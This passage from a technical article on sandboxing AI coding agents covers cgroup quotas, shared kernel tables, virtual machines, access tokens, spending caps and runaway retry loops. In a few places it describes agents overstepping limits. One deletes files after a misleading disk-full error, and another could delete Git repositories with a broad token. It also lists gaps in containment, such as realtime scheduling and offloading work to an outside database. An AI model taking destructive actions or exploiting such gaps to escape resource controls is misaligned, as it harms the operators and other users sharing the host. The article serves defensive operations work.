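The CPU quota, `cpu.max`, also doesn't apply to realtime processes, which the kernel runs ahead of ordinary ones. By default, code in a Docker container can't make itself realtime, but it can if the container is started with `--privileged` or `--cap-add SYS_NICE`. CPU quotas and weights also have no effect on processes scheduled by a custom scheduler loaded through sched_ext, as in *AgentCgroup*, unless that scheduler implements them.

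Even for ordinary processes, the quota counts CPU time rather than the work done. Heo notes that the controller ignores the processor's clock frequency. If a hot processor drops from 4 GHz to 2 GHz, a group with the same quota may get only about half as much done.

### What sandboxes on one kernel share

The kernel counts a shared page only against the first sandbox to use it, so the others can use that memory without it counting toward their limits. If ten sandboxes read a 1 GiB dataset in a shared tmpfs, the one that wrote it has 1 GiB less for its tests for as long as the files exist, while the other nine can still use their full limits.

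An operator can load the dataset from a separate group before any sandbox starts, so that the kernel charges the memory to that group. For ordinary files on disk, Heo suggests that a program that has read a lot of data others will need should use `POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED` to ask the kernel to drop it from the cache. The kernel then charges the next reader for the data. Giving each sandbox its own copy makes the accounting simplest but uses ten times the memory.

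Files that several groups write at once, such as a shared log, cause errors in both memory and disk accounting. Heo recommends avoiding this, which in practice means giving each sandbox its own log and build directory.

A strict write limit on one sandbox can delay others even when they write to separate files, because many filesystems record changes in a journal that all their users share. Heo warns that if the kernel slows a sandbox's writes while they hold a journal entry, more important work may have to wait for them. Giving each sandbox its own filesystem removes the shared journal, but the filesystems may still share a physical disk.

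Containers also share tables inside the kernel. `pids.max` protects the supply of process IDs, but cgroup controllers don't cover all of these tables. For example, development servers and test runners watch source files for changes, and the kernel limits the number of watches per user. Two containers that both run as user 1000 without separate user namespaces share one limit. Once they reach it, requests for new watches fail with ENOSPC, the error for a full disk, and the model may start deleting files to free space. Raising the limit or giving each sandbox a separate user ID fixes this problem.

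Academic researchers have also found that the kernel sometimes charges its own activity to a group other than the one that caused it.

A virtual machine reduces these problems because it has its own kernel, with separate process IDs, file watches and page cache. The host counts the work this kernel does for the agent's commands as the virtual machine's processor time and memory. A mistake inside the virtual machine may still cause the agent program to attribute usage to the wrong command, but it doesn't cause the host to count that usage against another sandbox.

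Virtual machines on the same host still send disk and network transfers through the host's kernel and compete for memory bandwidth and the processor's caches. A virtual machine also has no effect on requests that leave it through the network.

### Work that another service does

A process inherits its cgroup from its parent, so when code in a sandbox sends a request to an existing service, the kernel charges the work to the service's cgroup rather than the sandbox's.

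Suppose an agent's script sends a query to a PostgreSQL database that runs outside the sandbox and serves several projects. The query sorts 50 GB of data and keeps a processor busy for ten minutes. The script uses a few megabytes and sleeps until the answer arrives, so the sandbox looks idle while the other projects' queries slow down.

The same thing can happen within one sandbox if each tool call has its own cgroup. Gradle, a build tool for Java, leaves a background process running after the first build and sends later builds to it. The kernel charges all of them to the first call's group, so the second call seems to need hardly any memory. If the agent program cleans up the first call's group during the second build, that build fails. Running Gradle with `--no-daemon` avoids most of this but makes each build slower to start.

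The simplest remedy for a database is to run a separate copy inside the sandbox, where its work counts toward the sandbox's limits. This works better for test data than for a 50 GB production database. If the database has to stay outside, it needs its own limits. PostgreSQL can stop queries that run too long, but a client can turn that timeout off for its own session. A cap on connections for the agent's database user is harder to bypass, though a single connection can still run one resource-intensive query after another.

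### Commands that are cheap to run and costly in effect

A command's resource use doesn't indicate its consequences. Deleting a repository on a Git host takes one web request, which might use 10 ms of processor time and a few megabytes of memory. A typical test run uses thousands of times as much, so any limit on processor time or memory low enough to stop the deletion would also stop the tests.

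A network rule that lets the agent fetch code from a Git host usually also lets it delete data there. The access token is a better control. With a read-only token, the agent can't change or delete anything on the host. If the agent has to push its work, the operator can limit the token to one repository and protect the main branch, but the agent can still damage whatever it is allowed to write to. The operator can repair that damage from a backup the agent can't reach, but a backup doesn't undo a sent message or a leaked file.

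These limits also do not count money spent on paid services. A script that makes 1,000 requests at $0.50 each, using 10 ms of CPU time per request, spends $500 in ten seconds of CPU time. The start-up hook that kept opening Claude Code sessions cost its developer about $600 in a similar way.

A spending cap at the provider limits how much an agent can spend. It should apply to a key that only this agent uses, because on a shared account one faulty script can use up the cap and cut off everyone else. An agent that uses several paid services needs a cap at each one. Some providers count charges with a delay, so the final bill can still exceed the cap. The agent can also waste money without exceeding the cap.

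### Loops and retries within the limits

An endless loop with one thread uses at most half of a two-CPU quota, so `nr_throttled` stays at zero. If the loop allocates nothing, memory use stays flat and the pressure files show almost no waiting. The kernel's metrics all indicate a healthy sandbox, even though the loop uses 24 CPU hours a day. A long simulation that is about to produce a result would show the same metrics.

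A wall-clock timeout on the tool call stops an infinite loop, but the operator has to guess how long useful work can take. A ten-minute timeout ends most such loops early but also kills a slow build. The agent program can check for progress instead, for example by ending a command only when it has printed nothing for ten minutes, but this doesn't stop a loop that prints a line on each iteration.

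Pointless retries are hard to catch with these limits because each command ends normally. Suppose a model can't fix a failing test because the test needs a server that the network rules block. It edits the code and reruns the two-minute suite every five minutes. In eight hours it makes 96 attempts, none of which comes near a limit. The charges for the model may well exceed the cost of the sandbox.

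A cap on the number of tool calls, the number of tokens or the total cost eventually stops such a session. The agent program can also check for repetition, but repeated commands alone are weak evidence, since agents often rerun the same tests during ordinary debugging. Stronger evidence is the same test failing with the same message after several different edits. The agent program could then pause and ask a person, which causes little delay if someone is there to answer. In an unattended overnight run, it must either stop a task that might have succeeded or continue and incur the cost of more attempts.
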